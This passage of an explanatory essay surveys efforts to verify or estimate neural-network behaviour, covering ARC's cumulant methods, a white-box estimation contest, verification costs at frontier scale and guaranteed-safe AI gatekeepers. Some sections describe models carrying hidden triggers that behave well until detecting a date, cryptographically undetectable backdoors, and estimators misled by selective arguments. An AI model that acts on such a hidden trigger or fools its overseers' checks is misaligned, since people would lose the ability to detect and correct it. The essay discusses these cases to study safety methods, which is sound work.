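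3. At a ReLU layer, treat each unit's input as Gaussian and use a standard formula to find the mean and variance of its output. If the input has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean output is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$.
4. Multiply the covariance of each pair of units by the probability that the first is active and the probability that the second is.
5. Repeat for each layer, then report the mean of the output.

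If the inputs to the two-unit example are independent standard normal variables, then $t_1$ and $t_2$ each have variance 2, and their covariance is zero. Each unit outputs $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56, on average, so the estimate for the mean of $f$ is exactly correct at $2/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.13.

Errors appear in the next layer. If a ReLU unit there receives $z_1 - z_2$, its input has mean 0 and variance 1.36, so the formula gives an average output of 0.47. The true average is 0.40, because $z_1 - z_2$ is far from Gaussian and equals zero a quarter of the time. In a wide network, each unit adds up hundreds of such terms. By the central limit theorem, sums of many small independent terms are close to Gaussian, so the approximation improves with width.

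Higher orders correct more of the remaining error, but a layer of $n$ units has about $n^K$ cumulants of order $K$. Wu and colleagues also found that the error of the straightforward version of the method stayed the same however wide the network was, because cumulants that involve the same unit more than once, such as variances, do not shrink with width. They therefore calculate these cumulants more carefully and, for odd $K$, track one extra number that summarizes the next order.

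### Results on wide random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on untrained networks. They drew every weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $2/n$, where $n$ is the width, and used standard normal inputs. The algorithm uses a particular network's weights to estimate its average output without running the network.

Sampling reaches a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$ by running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. Each run takes about $n^2$ operations, for a total of $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm needs only about $n/\varepsilon^2$, which is $n$ times fewer. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It also requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most about $1/n^2$, since at looser tolerances sampling needs few runs.

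They tested the estimates on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, checking them against 17 billion samples per network. With two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4.

Unlike sampling, this method gets less accurate as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$ for $L$ hidden layers. The operation counts also leave out redundant work that more efficient code could avoid. Measured by running time, the method still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that sampling often does better.

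The results on rare events matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a unit's input exceeds 3, so that the average output became the probability of passing the test. They compared the $K = 3$ method with 5,695 samples, which took about as much computation. An event with a probability of one in 570,000 will almost certainly not appear in that many samples, but at such probabilities their method's typical error was below 30% of the true value. It remained the best method tested down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695. Below that, no method did much better than guessing zero.

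Part of this gain comes from extrapolation, which sampling can also use. The second-best method ran the network to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of the final unit's input, then calculated the probability from them. Cumulant propagation did better because it estimated the same quantities more accurately.

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, they can also replace the sampled loss in training. Wu and colleagues trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using gradient descent on the estimated difference between them. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. Wu and colleagues suggest that sampling errors average out over many steps, while the estimate's errors may keep pushing the weights in the same direction. Training also makes the weights less random, so the guarantees for random networks no longer apply.

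The eventual aim is to train models to avoid dangerous events that never occur in the training data. But training can make particular high-order cumulants large, and the current method assumes they are zero. ARC thinks the algorithm will need "advice" about which ones to track, updated at each training step. ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

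### The matching sampling principle

ARC now judges its methods by whether they can compete with sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* states a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It is roughly that every network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. The explanation can be no longer than a constant multiple of the network's list of weights, and it need not make sense to people. To prevent the explanation from just stating the answer, the conjecture requires a single explanation to work, on average, for questions chosen at random from a whole family.

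The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it follows from the network's structure. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. An estimate based on sampling would be that the network outputs 1 on most inputs. A mechanistic estimate would include those 100 results but leave the prediction for all other inputs unchanged until there was a reason to revise it. ARC has no formal definition of the term.

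The main argument for the principle is that any large departure from the default estimate must have a cause. For example, a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs might seem as if it should output 1 half the time, but do so only 49% of the time. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. Over $2^{100}$ inputs, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. Different parts of the circuit may be correlated because they use the same inputs, and an explanation can point this out. Or only the first ten inputs may matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then identifies those ten inputs, and the algorithm checks 1,024 cases instead of drawing 10,000 samples.

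Christiano and colleagues also cite the history of mathematics as evidence. In 1853, Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians eventually found a heuristic explanation, as they have for most well-studied patterns of this kind. But these patterns were simple enough for people to notice, so their history is weak evidence about the much more complicated patterns in a trained network.

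If the principle is true, ARC expects mechanistic estimates to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a model's output counts as catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Estimating the three probabilities roughly takes about three million samples, while observing a catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$.

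An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so a second version of the conjecture is that an algorithm can build the explanation while the network trains, using about as much computation as the training itself. ARC estimates that this would double the computation needed to make a model.

### AlgZoo and a network with 432 parameters

Even tiny trained networks are still a long way from meeting this standard. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) collects networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that read a sequence one number at a time and report the position of the second-largest number.

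| Parameters | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Result of ARC's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

The smallest network is linear on each of a few regions of the input space, and ARC worked through the regions one by one. For the network with 32 parameters, approximate symmetries kept the number of cases manageable. The number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length, so neither approach is enough for the largest network in the table.

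Researchers looked for units with a recognizable function in a trained network of 16 units. One unit approximately stores the largest number up to the step before last. Others store the largest number with one position left out, minus the latest input. Five units fit this account, but most of the other 11 have denser connections that nobody has explained. The researchers understood the idea well enough to build a larger network by hand that is 99% accurate, but they could not use that understanding to produce a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, partly because they had no way to handle the errors in their approximations.

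Estimating this network's accuracy by sampling 10,000 inputs takes about 30 million multiplications and is typically correct to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching the performance of sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo models, including the one with 432 parameters, would be a major research breakthrough.

### The estimation challenge

In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to improve on the methods for random networks, with prizes of at least $100,000. Entrants receive the weights of an untrained ReLU network and estimate the average output of each unit. They may analyse the weights, run the network or do both, as AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* explains. According to AIcrowd's *problem setup*, the score is the squared error at the final layer, multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, or by 0.1 if that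 share is smaller.

The first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. One successful entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling on 50 public test networks. But it made little use of the weights beyond running the network. It replaced random inputs with a fixed set of points, the same for every network, chosen to give the exact average over a sphere of any polynomial up to degree five. It also used a fast method of matrix multiplication. The entry therefore shows that there are better ways to learn from running a network than ordinary sampling, but it gives little support to the idea that analysing the weights is better.

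The depth of these networks is a disadvantage for cumulant propagation, whose error grew with depth in tests by Wu and colleagues. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* gives the rules for the second phase, which used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, with submissions due by 17 October 2026. Their ratio of depth to width is eight times smaller, so they should suit cumulant propagation better if the conjecture about depth is right.

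### ARC's new direction

Christiano has since returned to ARC as executive director. *Returning to ARC* (2026) describes a plan to find explanations of trained networks automatically, use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and then train models against those predictions. The plan depends on two hypotheses. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which the essay describes as very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and the essay gives this a probability below 50%.

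The essay gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. It also gives a significant probability that, if the approach fails, the failure will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

### When an estimate is wrong

A sound verifier returns "unknown" when it fails, whereas a failed estimate is a number that may look just like a correct one. In the example with three conditions, a hidden trigger might cause all three at once. Each condition would still have a probability of one in a million, but the catastrophe would then have the same probability, a trillion times higher than the estimate of $10^{-18}$. Anyone building a deceptive model would have good reason to include such a trigger.

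Some failures do not need an adversary. With $K = 2$ it is possible to track every covariance, but at higher orders this takes too much computation, and Christiano and colleagues show that leaving some out can give impossible answers. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that $Y$ has covariance 0.9 with each of the others. If nobody has calculated the covariance of $X$ and $Z$, the method takes it to be zero, which gives

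$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X - 2Y + Z)^2\big] = 6 - 3.6 - 3.6 + 0 = -1.2.$$

A square cannot have a negative average. A more sensible guess for the missing covariance is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, which gives 0.42. But Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient repair of this kind for higher orders. Setting every negative estimate to zero would discard information, and the estimate of a sum would no longer equal the sum of the estimates. They think an estimator that respected all sum-of-squares proofs would be a major step forward.

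Selective arguments can also mislead an estimator. If a quantity is the sum of many terms that are each 1 or −1, someone who reveals only the positive terms can push the estimate far above the truth, even though every argument is correct. Letting two opponents take turns does not always help, because one side's arguments may move the estimate further per step. Christiano and colleagues conclude that an estimate is reasonable only if nobody has cherry-picked the arguments behind it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. That would rule out some systematic mistakes, but not those caused by a connection missing from the arguments.

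ARC argues that these risks are worth accepting because the realistic alternative for large models is sampling, which misses rare failures such as the one triggered by a secret prompt. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests in earlier years might never reveal the problem, however many are run, but the weights must contain the mechanism that checks the date. An estimator that found this mechanism could give a warning, even without a proof.

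ARC proposes using the history of the weights to handle models that someone has designed to mislead. The algorithm that writes the explanation would have access to the whole training process. If that process tried many candidate networks and kept one with an unusual average output, the explanation could record this, and the estimator would accept it without checking. This could work for a developer who controls the training, but not for someone who downloads a model of unknown origin.

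An estimator that did not have to trust the explanation might need n times as much computation for a model with n parameters, or a billion times as much for a billion-parameter model. ARC does not expect that to be feasible. Wu and colleagues list adversarially chosen networks as an open problem and think any solution will probably need access to the process that selected the weights.

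## Can any method reach frontier-scale models?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a convenient test case because its developer has published its weights and dimensions. DeepSeek (2026) released the model in April 2026 with 1.6 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. It has 61 layers, and each token's vector has 7,168 entries, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The feed-forward part of each layer consists of 385 small networks called experts, with 3,072 units each. One expert processes every token, and a router picks six of the other 384, so each token uses 49 billion of the parameters. A larger open-weight model, Kimi K3, followed in July. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters and 93 layers, which would make the estimates below up to several times larger.

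### What each method would cost

Suppose we want to bound a model's scores for the next token after a ten-token prompt, when every entry of the tokens' vectors can change slightly. These changes can alter the router's choices, so a sound method has to allow for all the experts. It must therefore handle 61 × 385 × 3,072 ≈ 72 million units per token, or 720 million for the whole prompt. The times below assume $10^{18}$ operations per second, about the peak speed of a thousand H100 processors, and ignore memory and communication.

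| Method | What it has to process | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 49 billion parameters per token | $10^{12}$ | a millionth of a second |
| Interval pass | all 1.6 trillion parameters per token | $6 \times 10^{13}$ | under a thousandth of a second |
| Full linear bound propagation | a backward pass for each of 720 million units | $10^{22}$ | a few hours |
| Dense SDP, one step of the solver | a matrix with 720 million rows | $10^{26}$ | 4 years |
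| Case splitting | up to $10^{217}$ cases | $10^{230}$ | $10^{205}$ years |
| Running every ten-token prompt | $10^{51}$ prompts | $10^{62}$ | $4 \times 10^{36}$ years |

Linear propagation takes about $10^{13}$ operations per backward pass, and the total is only about a thousandth of the $10^{25}$ operations used in training. (The training figure assumes the standard six operations per active parameter for each of the 33 trillion training tokens.) But doubling the prompt length quadruples the total, because there are twice as many units and each backward pass takes twice as long. At the full million tokens, the computation would take millions of years.

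The matrix for the dense SDP would fill about two exabytes, and a solver would need dozens of steps, each taking four years. The case-splitting figure is based on the assumptions that the bounds leave only one unit in a million undecided and that the units are ReLUs, although DeepSeek's are smooth. Many of those cases might close early, but even if each case took only as long as an interval pass, the cluster could examine about a billion cases a day, enough for 30 levels of splitting.

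Enumeration becomes infeasible even for very short prompts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{50}$ prompts of ten tokens, and DeepSeek's vocabulary of 128,000 gives about ten times as many. The cluster could run every two-token prompt in about half an hour, but running every three-token prompt would take six and a half years.

Interval and linear propagation would finish, but they would prove nothing useful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's normalization layers keep each entry of a vector below $\sqrt{7168}$, or about 85, apart from a learned scale. If the weights behaved like the random ones discussed earlier, intervals that started with a radius of 0.001 would pass that limit after three matrix multiplications. From then on, the bounds would be the same for every prompt. Linear propagation would stay informative for longer, but the model has 61 layers, and in the tests on GPT-2 small, CROWN could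 certify which token a head attends to most in only 0.2% of cases by the second layer.

### A pessimistic argument

These figures suggest an argument that verification cannot reach the largest models:

- Exact verification is intractable, so any proof has to rely on affordable bounds.
- Affordable bounds are vacuous on ordinary large models.
- Training a model to have tight bounds costs too much capability.
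- Nobody can write the properties that matter most as formal specifications, so even a tight bound would not help.

The claim about exact verification rests on NP-completeness, which is a worst-case result, and verifiers have resolved every ACAS Xu query despite it. For a large model, it is still unknown how much of its good behaviour has a short explanation.

Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* discusses Christiano's no-coincidence conjecture, which is relevant to this question. The conjecture concerns a network that reads $2n$ bits and outputs $n$ numbers, where an input is bad if all the outputs are negative. In a random network, each output is negative about half the time, so an input is bad with probability about $2^{-n}$. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs, so we expect about $2^n$ bad ones. A network with no bad inputs would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something about its weights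 explained it. Christiano conjectures that such a network always has a short piece of evidence that distinguishes it from a random one with, say, 99% confidence.

Aaronson is sceptical, and suspects that when a network avoids every bad input, it may typically do so for some inscrutable reason. Aaronson and John Dunbar have worked out when the question makes sense for random networks. The count above is reliable only if the outputs on different inputs are close to independent. For networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep, near-independence holds exactly when the activation function averages zero on standard normal inputs. The ReLU meets this condition only if it is shifted down by its average.

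Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that there is evidence, not proof, and the evidence might be very hard to find. It also concerns coincidences, but someone could hide a behaviour on purpose. Aaronson cites a 2022 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues arguing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor that nobody can efficiently detect in certain kinds of model. Other researchers have since pointed out technical problems with that paper. Still, the structure that makes an honestly trained model easier to verify doesn't help if a developer deliberately disguises it.

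### The price of tight bounds

Nothing in the earlier sections contradicts the claim that tractable bounds are vacuous on ordinary large models. LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, does have useful certificates, because its designers built it to have them.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro could not have a certificate like LipNeXt's, which requires a Lipschitz constant, without changes to its design. As the input changes smoothly, one expert's score can overtake another's, and the router then swaps one expert for the other. The two experts generally compute different things, so the output jumps, and a function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant.

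*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) measures how much accuracy ordinary transformers lose when their Lipschitz constant is limited. The researchers constrained the weights throughout training so that they could always calculate an upper bound on the constant. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21% of the tokens in a sample of internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model of the same kind. The constrained transformer matched that figure only when the researchers let the bound rise to $10^{264}$. If the leading token is ahead by one point, a bound that large guarantees the prediction only against input changes smaller than about $10^{-264}$, far below the rounding error of any computer in use.

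The loss of accuracy is large, but it is weak evidence for a general law. The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the bound, in which case a better way of calculating it would reduce the loss of accuracy. Constrained models trained with the Muon optimizer also reached the same performance at a lower bound than those trained with the more common AdamW. DeepSeek trained most of V4's parameters with Muon. The constrained models also trained without layer normalization, which causes trouble for other verification methods. Nobody has reported whether the loss of accuracy shrinks or grows in models a thousand times larger.

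Developers would also have to want the certificate, and they are unlikely to give up much capability for it. A model that predicts text much less accurately cannot compete with ordinary models as a general assistant, and a Lipschitz bound covers only small changes to token vectors, which users cannot make by typing.

### Properties that nobody can write down

The case against verification is hardest to answer on specifications. Aaronson notes that famous theorems about checking a powerful but untrustworthy prover all start from a mathematical statement, and suggests that finding such a statement for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" may be 90% of the problem.

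DNA synthesis has become the standard example in this debate. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who argue that provable safety is the only way to control very capable AI, proposed synthesis machines with a proof that they cannot make dangerous DNA. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists do not know what much of our genetic material does, and predicting the effects of a new sequence would require quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

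Current cell simulations fall far short of what a proof about the human body would require. In 2022, one of the most advanced covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately minimal cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm. A proof would also need accurate measurements of the body's starting state.

Andrew Dickson also gives examples outside biology. Engineers formally verified parts of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but their proof ruled out certain bugs and did not cover the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software. Harm from a chatbot is even harder to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context, so a specification of "misinformation" would have to describe what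 readers already believe and what they will do with the picture.

Omohundro replies that physicists already have complete laws for everyday conditions, and that each branch of engineering has formal models built on them. More importantly, Omohundro wants engineers to design machines so that a proof is possible, rather than try to prove things about arbitrary systems. For example, a synthesizer could compare every order with a list of known pathogens, which is an exact specification that is easy to check. This narrower version avoids most of Hatfield-Dodds's objection, but it does nothing about pathogens that are not on the list.

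The point about physics is weaker. Engineers predict the behaviour of a bridge or a fluid by using different approximations for each problem and adjusting them with measurements, not by deriving it from particle physics. Each approximation adds an assumption that the proof cannot check.

Software has the same difficulty even though its code is fully known. One can prove that a robot's program never drives two motors in opposite directions. Proving that the program never harms anything else would require ruling out every sequence of ordinary requests that might trigger an undiscovered bug in a database server, so the specification would have to include the server and everything else the program could reach.

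When others asked whether this approach could prove that a brain-like system would always act safely, Omohundro described a different goal, protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. That requires software without security holes, hardware that does not leak secrets, and cryptography that resists a stated class of attacker. These properties have formal specifications, so the objection about specifications applies to the behaviour of a general-purpose model but not to many of the systems around it.

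Hatfield-Dodds also claims that even a few billion parameters are far too many for verification tools. This is right for ordinary language models, but LipNeXt is an exception among image classifiers. Hatfield-Dodds further claims that conclusions about real numbers are irrelevant because computers use floating-point numbers, but Murray's corrected certificates show that a verifier can sometimes allow for the difference.

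### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

*On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) seems to answer this question conclusively. Its theorem states that no procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, general and tractable at once, although any two of these are possible together. Soundness has its usual meaning, and tractability means that the procedure runs in time polynomial in the size of the model. Generality means that the approval covers every possible input and that the procedure is complete, so it approves every aligned system.

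The theorem depends mostly on the requirement of completeness. Exact verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks, so a sound and complete verifier cannot always run in polynomial time unless P equals NP. This step is correct, and it is enough to establish the theorem's conclusion for linear specifications.

Agarwal adds that the problem is undecidable for transformers, which would mean that no algorithm could solve it even with unlimited time. That result requires a transformer with unlimited precision or an unlimited chain of reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses numbers of finite precision and stops at a million tokens, so it has finitely many possible prompts and responses. Checking them all is possible in principle, but it would take far too long to be practical.

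The other two parts of the proof are much weaker. One is the argument that a fast procedure cannot be sound because it can examine only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of those while differing elsewhere. This is the secret prompt problem, and it does limit testing, but a procedure that reads the weights doesn't need to examine inputs one at a time. In the two-unit example, one line of algebra bounded the output on infinitely many points. The theorem excludes such methods by assuming that the verifier uses "only finite evaluation access".

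The remaining part relies on two contradictory assumptions. Agarwal requires alignment to be a semantic property, meaning it depends only on the function the network computes. The proof then assumes that two networks can compute exactly the same function, for example when one is a copy of the other with its neurons reordered, and yet differ in alignment. The evidence for this second assumption comes from systems that behave alike in training and differently afterwards. But those systems do not compute the same function, because two networks that agree on every input also agree after any change in circumstances.

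The theorem therefore rules out less than its name suggests. It does not apply to a verifier that may answer "unknown", to a bounded input set, or to a model that someone designed to be easy to verify. Suppose the last operation in a network replaces any output above 5 with 5. Anyone can prove at once, for every input and however large the network is, that its output never exceeds 5. This proof is sound, fast and valid for all inputs. It is not complete, since it misses networks that stay below 5 for some other reason. (DeepSeek's engineers added a clamp of this kind inside V4's experts to make training more stable, so each unit has a fixed range that anyone can read off the design.)

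Agarwal accepts that weaker guarantees remain possible and lists verification over bounded input sets, statistical testing and interpretability as worthwhile. Given the theorem, it is useful to ask anyone who claims to have verified a model which of the three requirements they relaxed.

### What AI proof-finding changes

AI has recently become very good at finding proofs. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a proof by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The paper is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). Go Check Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) that its auditors rebuilt the formal version and that three independent proof checkers all accepted it.

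AI can also write very long formal proofs. Udinmwen's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (2026) reports that Claude turned the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long. A checker can accept a proof of that size without anyone understanding it, which removes an old objection to very long proofs about neural networks.

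A better prover reduces the time it takes to find a proof, but not the length of the shortest proof. If every proof of some property in a given format has at least $2^{80}$ steps, no prover can write one down. The prover can still look for another format, in which the proof may be much shorter. For the network of 100 paired units discussed earlier, an AI might immediately find the one-sentence argument instead of splitting cases. AI could also do the slow work of devising compact proofs.

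How much this helps with large models depends on why they behave well. Mathematicians study the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect it to be true for a reason, but a trained model may avoid some bad output only because millions of small terms happen to cancel. Even for the tiny Max-of-K transformers, noise loosened the bounds that the shortest proofs gave. Some properties of large models may have no proof much shorter than running the model on every input.

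Another, simpler obstacle is that many of the properties people would like to prove about current models are false, as BEAVER's results on toxic text showed. For such a model, even a perfect prover would return a counterexample instead of a safety proof. The counterexample would be useful to the model's developer, who would then have to change the model before anyone could prove it safe.

Formal proofs can also establish the wrong statement. Novaknown reports that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files OpenAI released with its mathematical papers did not state the theorem claimed in the paper. In mathematics, an auditor can compare the formal statement with a well-known problem, as Go Check Yourself did. A property such as "the model never helps anyone build a weapon" has no accepted statement to compare the formal version with.

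AI provers are therefore making the most progress where a specification already exists. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes an agent called Aristotle that fixed bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers and proved that a faster version was equivalent to the original. Another company is formalizing the low-level language of NVIDIA's graphics processors to prove that the programs running on them are correct. Such proofs could close part of the gap between a network as defined mathematically and the network a data centre runs. They would show that the hardware computes the model faithfully, regardless of how the model behaves.

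### One prompt or one component

Narrower claims can be verified even for very large models. BEAVER averaged 511 forward passes per prompt in its toxicity tests on a model with 70 billion parameters. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that many passes, enough to generate 511 tokens, would take about $5 \times 10^{13}$ operations, roughly as many as the interval pass in the table. So exact bounds for one listed prompt and a short response are feasible at frontier scale. They are much harder to compute for long responses, and DeepSeek's model usually generates a chain of reasoning before its answer.

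Individual attention heads are another possible target. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 128 heads in each of 61 layers, or 7,808 in total. Ataei's semidefinite method took 22 seconds per head on GPT-2 small. At that rate, one computer could bound all of DeepSeek's heads in two days, but they are eight times as wide and the matrices would be much larger, so it would probably take longer. But nobody has a good way to combine the bounds, even within one block of GPT-2 small.

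A certificate for a component is most useful when that component alone determines whether something dangerous happens. No single attention head in a large language model does this, but developers can place the model inside a larger system where a small component does.

### Checking what a model produces

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a three-part approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI's behaviour meets the specification in the world model. They argue that developers should have to provide such guarantees above some level of risk or capability, and that systems with guarantees could stay competitive with those without.

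One approach leaves the large model unverified and checks each of its outputs. The model might write a program and a proof of its correctness, and a small trusted checker would reject the program if the proof failed. The model's size does not affect the checker, and the method needs no assumptions about the model's inner workings or goals. However, the model could still exploit anything the specification left out.

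For machines that act continuously, a gatekeeper can combine a monitor with a simple backup controller. Suppose an AI drives a car and the backup controller only brakes. At speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$, the car needs $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 20 metres per second and 5 metres per second squared, that is 40 metres. Before each action, the monitor calculates the car's resulting position and speed. If the car could still stop before the nearest obstacle, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise, the backup controller brakes. By induction, the car can always stop in time, because every permitted action leaves room to brake. The proof covers only this inequality and the brakes, so it applies equally to a network with 300 units and one with a trillion parameters.

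The proof still assumes that the sensors detect the obstacle and that the road is dry. In a more complicated machine, the backup controller may be a neural network, and someone has to prove that it keeps the machine stable. A common method is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target state, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step. If a controller halves the error $x$ at each step, then $x^2$ is such a function, because it falls to a quarter of its value at each step. For harder systems, an AI can train a second network to act as the Lyapunov function. A verifier of the kind described earlier then has to check only two small networks.

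Hatfield-Dodds thinks this approach moves the problem instead of solving it, because a sceptic now has to be convinced that the world model matches the world. At that point, Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to study the possible threats directly. Engineers can manage this objection for the car by measuring braking distances and adding a margin, but nobody has a world model for advice, persuasion or scientific research.

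A related proposal is to have AI write ordinary verified software and then use that software in place of general-purpose AI. Hatfield-Dodds likes the first half but doubts the second, for two reasons. First, hand-specified software will not match machine learning at the tasks where learning works best. Second, a user can easily turn a tool that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and automatically carrying that action out.

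The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI research programme in 2024 to try to put Dalrymple's ideas into practice, with £59 million of funding and Dalrymple as its director. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through verifiable gatekeepers.

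The programme has since cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon acquire the needed skills without a dedicated team. ARIA later dropped the second phase of its work on physical systems such as supply chains. That phase was supposed to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk models openly available, but companies have since done so.

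Nora Ammann has succeeded Dalrymple as director. Her revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved the £18 million meant for machine learning into tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs together, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. The programme changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of deployment, not because gatekeepers were shown to fail technically. It will now do less to find out whether they work on large physical systems.

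Ammann also expects the difficulty to shift to specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce. When AI agents do the proving, people have to concentrate on these because the checker does not catch errors in them. The programme therefore funds ways to help people write and audit specifications, and to find out what those affected by a system would accept.

Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration is a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on. One precedent is HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter with people on board. The work such proofs require has historically grown quickly with the size of the software, but AI may be able to reduce it. A verified firewall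 would limit what an attacker could do, whether a person or a frontier-scale model, and its proof would not need to involve the model's weights.
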